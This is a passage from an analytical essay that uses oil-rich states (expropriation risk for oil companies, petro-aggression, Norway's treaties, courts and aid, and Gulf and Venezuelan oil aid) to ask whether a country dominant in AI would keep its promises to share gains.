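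Paltseva and colleagues measured how many years each of 7,450 oil and gas fields, owned by 144 multinational companies, took to produce two-thirds of its output over a 35-year period. After the United States, Britain and France pulled back their military protection, their companies slowed production by about three years in countries where the leader faced few constraints, compared with countries where constraints were strong. Companies from other countries, which had never had the same protection, showed no clear change, apparently because they were already cautious.

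The companies went slowly so that the government would always have something to lose. In the study's model, a government keeps its word if

V ≥ (1 − e) × P,

where P is the profit it could seize today, V is what it expects from future cooperation, and e is the chance that a court or a foreign power would uphold the contract. Suppose P is 100. If e is 80%, future cooperation has to be worth at least 20. If nobody enforces the contract, it has to be worth 100, so the company holds back investment and promises larger payments later.

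A dominant AI power would expect to gain very little from future cooperation. If V, the value of that cooperation, were 2, the contract would have to be enforceable at least 98% of the time, and if V were zero, enforcement would have to be certain. The model overstates how reliable enforcement must be, because its only penalty for a failed attempt to break the contract is the end of the relationship. Much weaker courts could deter a leader who would lose office just for trying.

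This study comes closest to separating the two causes. It suggests that when foreigners lost the power to punish, domestic checks could still make a government's promises believable. But it measures how cautious companies were, not how often governments broke contracts. The countries with strong checks still wanted foreign investment, so the study can't show what those checks would have done without that incentive.

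Foreign governments could also supply chipmaking equipment gradually, but this would protect them only until the leading country could make the equipment itself.

### Oil and war

The same freedom from punishment could let a leader attack other countries. Colgan's *Petro-Aggression* defines a petrostate as a country whose net oil exports are worth at least 10% of GDP. Between 1945 and 2001, petrostates took part in an average of 0.69 military disputes a year, compared with 0.44 for other countries. The two groups differed little before about 1970.

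Colgan argues that leaders who use oil money to buy support and repress opponents can survive failures abroad that would normally end their careers. Saddam Hussein led Iraq into costly wars against Iran and Kuwait, gained almost nothing and stayed in power. This explanation depends on weak checks at home, but weak checks alone aren't enough to explain aggression. *Petro-Aggression* reports that among countries without much oil, revolutionary governments were about 50% more likely than others to start disputes, while among petrostates they were about 250% more likely.

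Hagerdal (2021) notes that the conservative oil monarchies are deeply autocratic but have started few disputes and been firm allies of the United States. Their rulers had little reason to upset an order that protected them and kept their exports moving. Saudi Arabia and Saddam's Iraq both had weak domestic checks, so the difference in their conduct must come from what their rulers wanted and how much they relied on outsiders. A state that led in AI would need less outside protection, so its conduct would depend more on the aims of whoever governed it.

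Military disputes are only indirect evidence of whether a country keeps its agreements, since a country can start a dispute without breaking an agreement, or the reverse. Most petrostates in Colgan's data were autocracies, so they are little evidence of how an oil-funded democracy behaves.

### Norway's promises

Norwegian voters rejected membership of what is now the European Union in 1972, just after oil production began, and again in 1994, when exports were at record levels. Ross and Voeten cite the argument that Norwegians could afford to stay out because Europe was unlikely to refuse their oil and gas. But Norway has belonged to the European Economic Area since 1994, so it follows most of the EU's single-market rules without a vote on them and pays for development projects in poorer member states.

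Norway also shared the Frigg gas field, which lay across its sea border with Britain, under a 1976 treaty that gave Norway about 61% of the gas and Britain the rest. The arrangement lasted until the field closed in 2004. But Britain could have drilled from its own side if Norway had broken the treaty, a remedy that countries without advanced AI would lack.

Norwegian courts have sometimes protected foreign companies from the government. In 1985, the Supreme Court ruled that the government couldn't make Phillips Petroleum and its partners pay royalties more often than their original terms required. But in 2013, soon after foreign investors bought large stakes in Norway's gas pipelines, the government cut the charges for using them by up to 90% on new contracts. The investors sued and lost in the Supreme Court in 2018. Even independent courts that hold a state to its promises may not protect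 everything foreign investors expected from it.

Foreign aid is closer to a promise to share gains. Rich countries accepted a United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income, and most have missed it. Norway has met it every year since 1976 and often gives about 1%. No foreign government can enforce the target, so Norway's record is mainly evidence that its voters and parties have been willing to give, not that courts or elections could make an unwilling government pay.

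The 2022 gas boom was a harder test of that willingness. Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up prices, and the Norwegian government's petroleum income more than quadrupled in a year. Aid fell to 0.86% of national income, below Norway's own 1% goal, and came to less than 5% of the petroleum income. Norway later promised Ukraine large sums over several years but kept most of the windfall. This wasn't a breach, because Norway had never promised to share it. Still, even generous voters didn't treat the windfall as a debt to the countries whose energy bills had paid for it.

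Norway also needs other countries far more than a dominant AI power would. It has fewer than six million people, borders Russia and relies on NATO for its defense. Its oil fund invests entirely abroad and owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, so foreign governments could do Norway great harm by seizing those shares. Domestic checks could explain Norway's good record, but so could its dependence on other countries.

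### Sharing oil money without elections

Autocracies have shared their oil income too. In the mid-1970s, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates gave several percent of their national income in foreign aid each year, a much larger share than Norway ever has. Voters couldn't have forced them to. From 2005, Venezuela sold oil to Caribbean countries on cheap long-term credit while Chávez was weakening the courts at home. Deliveries shrank as Venezuela's oil industry collapsed.

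These governments paid while they wanted something from the recipients, such as diplomatic support or help against a common enemy. None had made a binding promise to keep paying once it no longer needed them, so we can't tell from their record whether anyone would honor one. Voluntary sharing can end quickly. Egypt was one of the main recipients of Arab oil money while it was fighting Israel, but the donors cut off their aid when it made peace in 1979.
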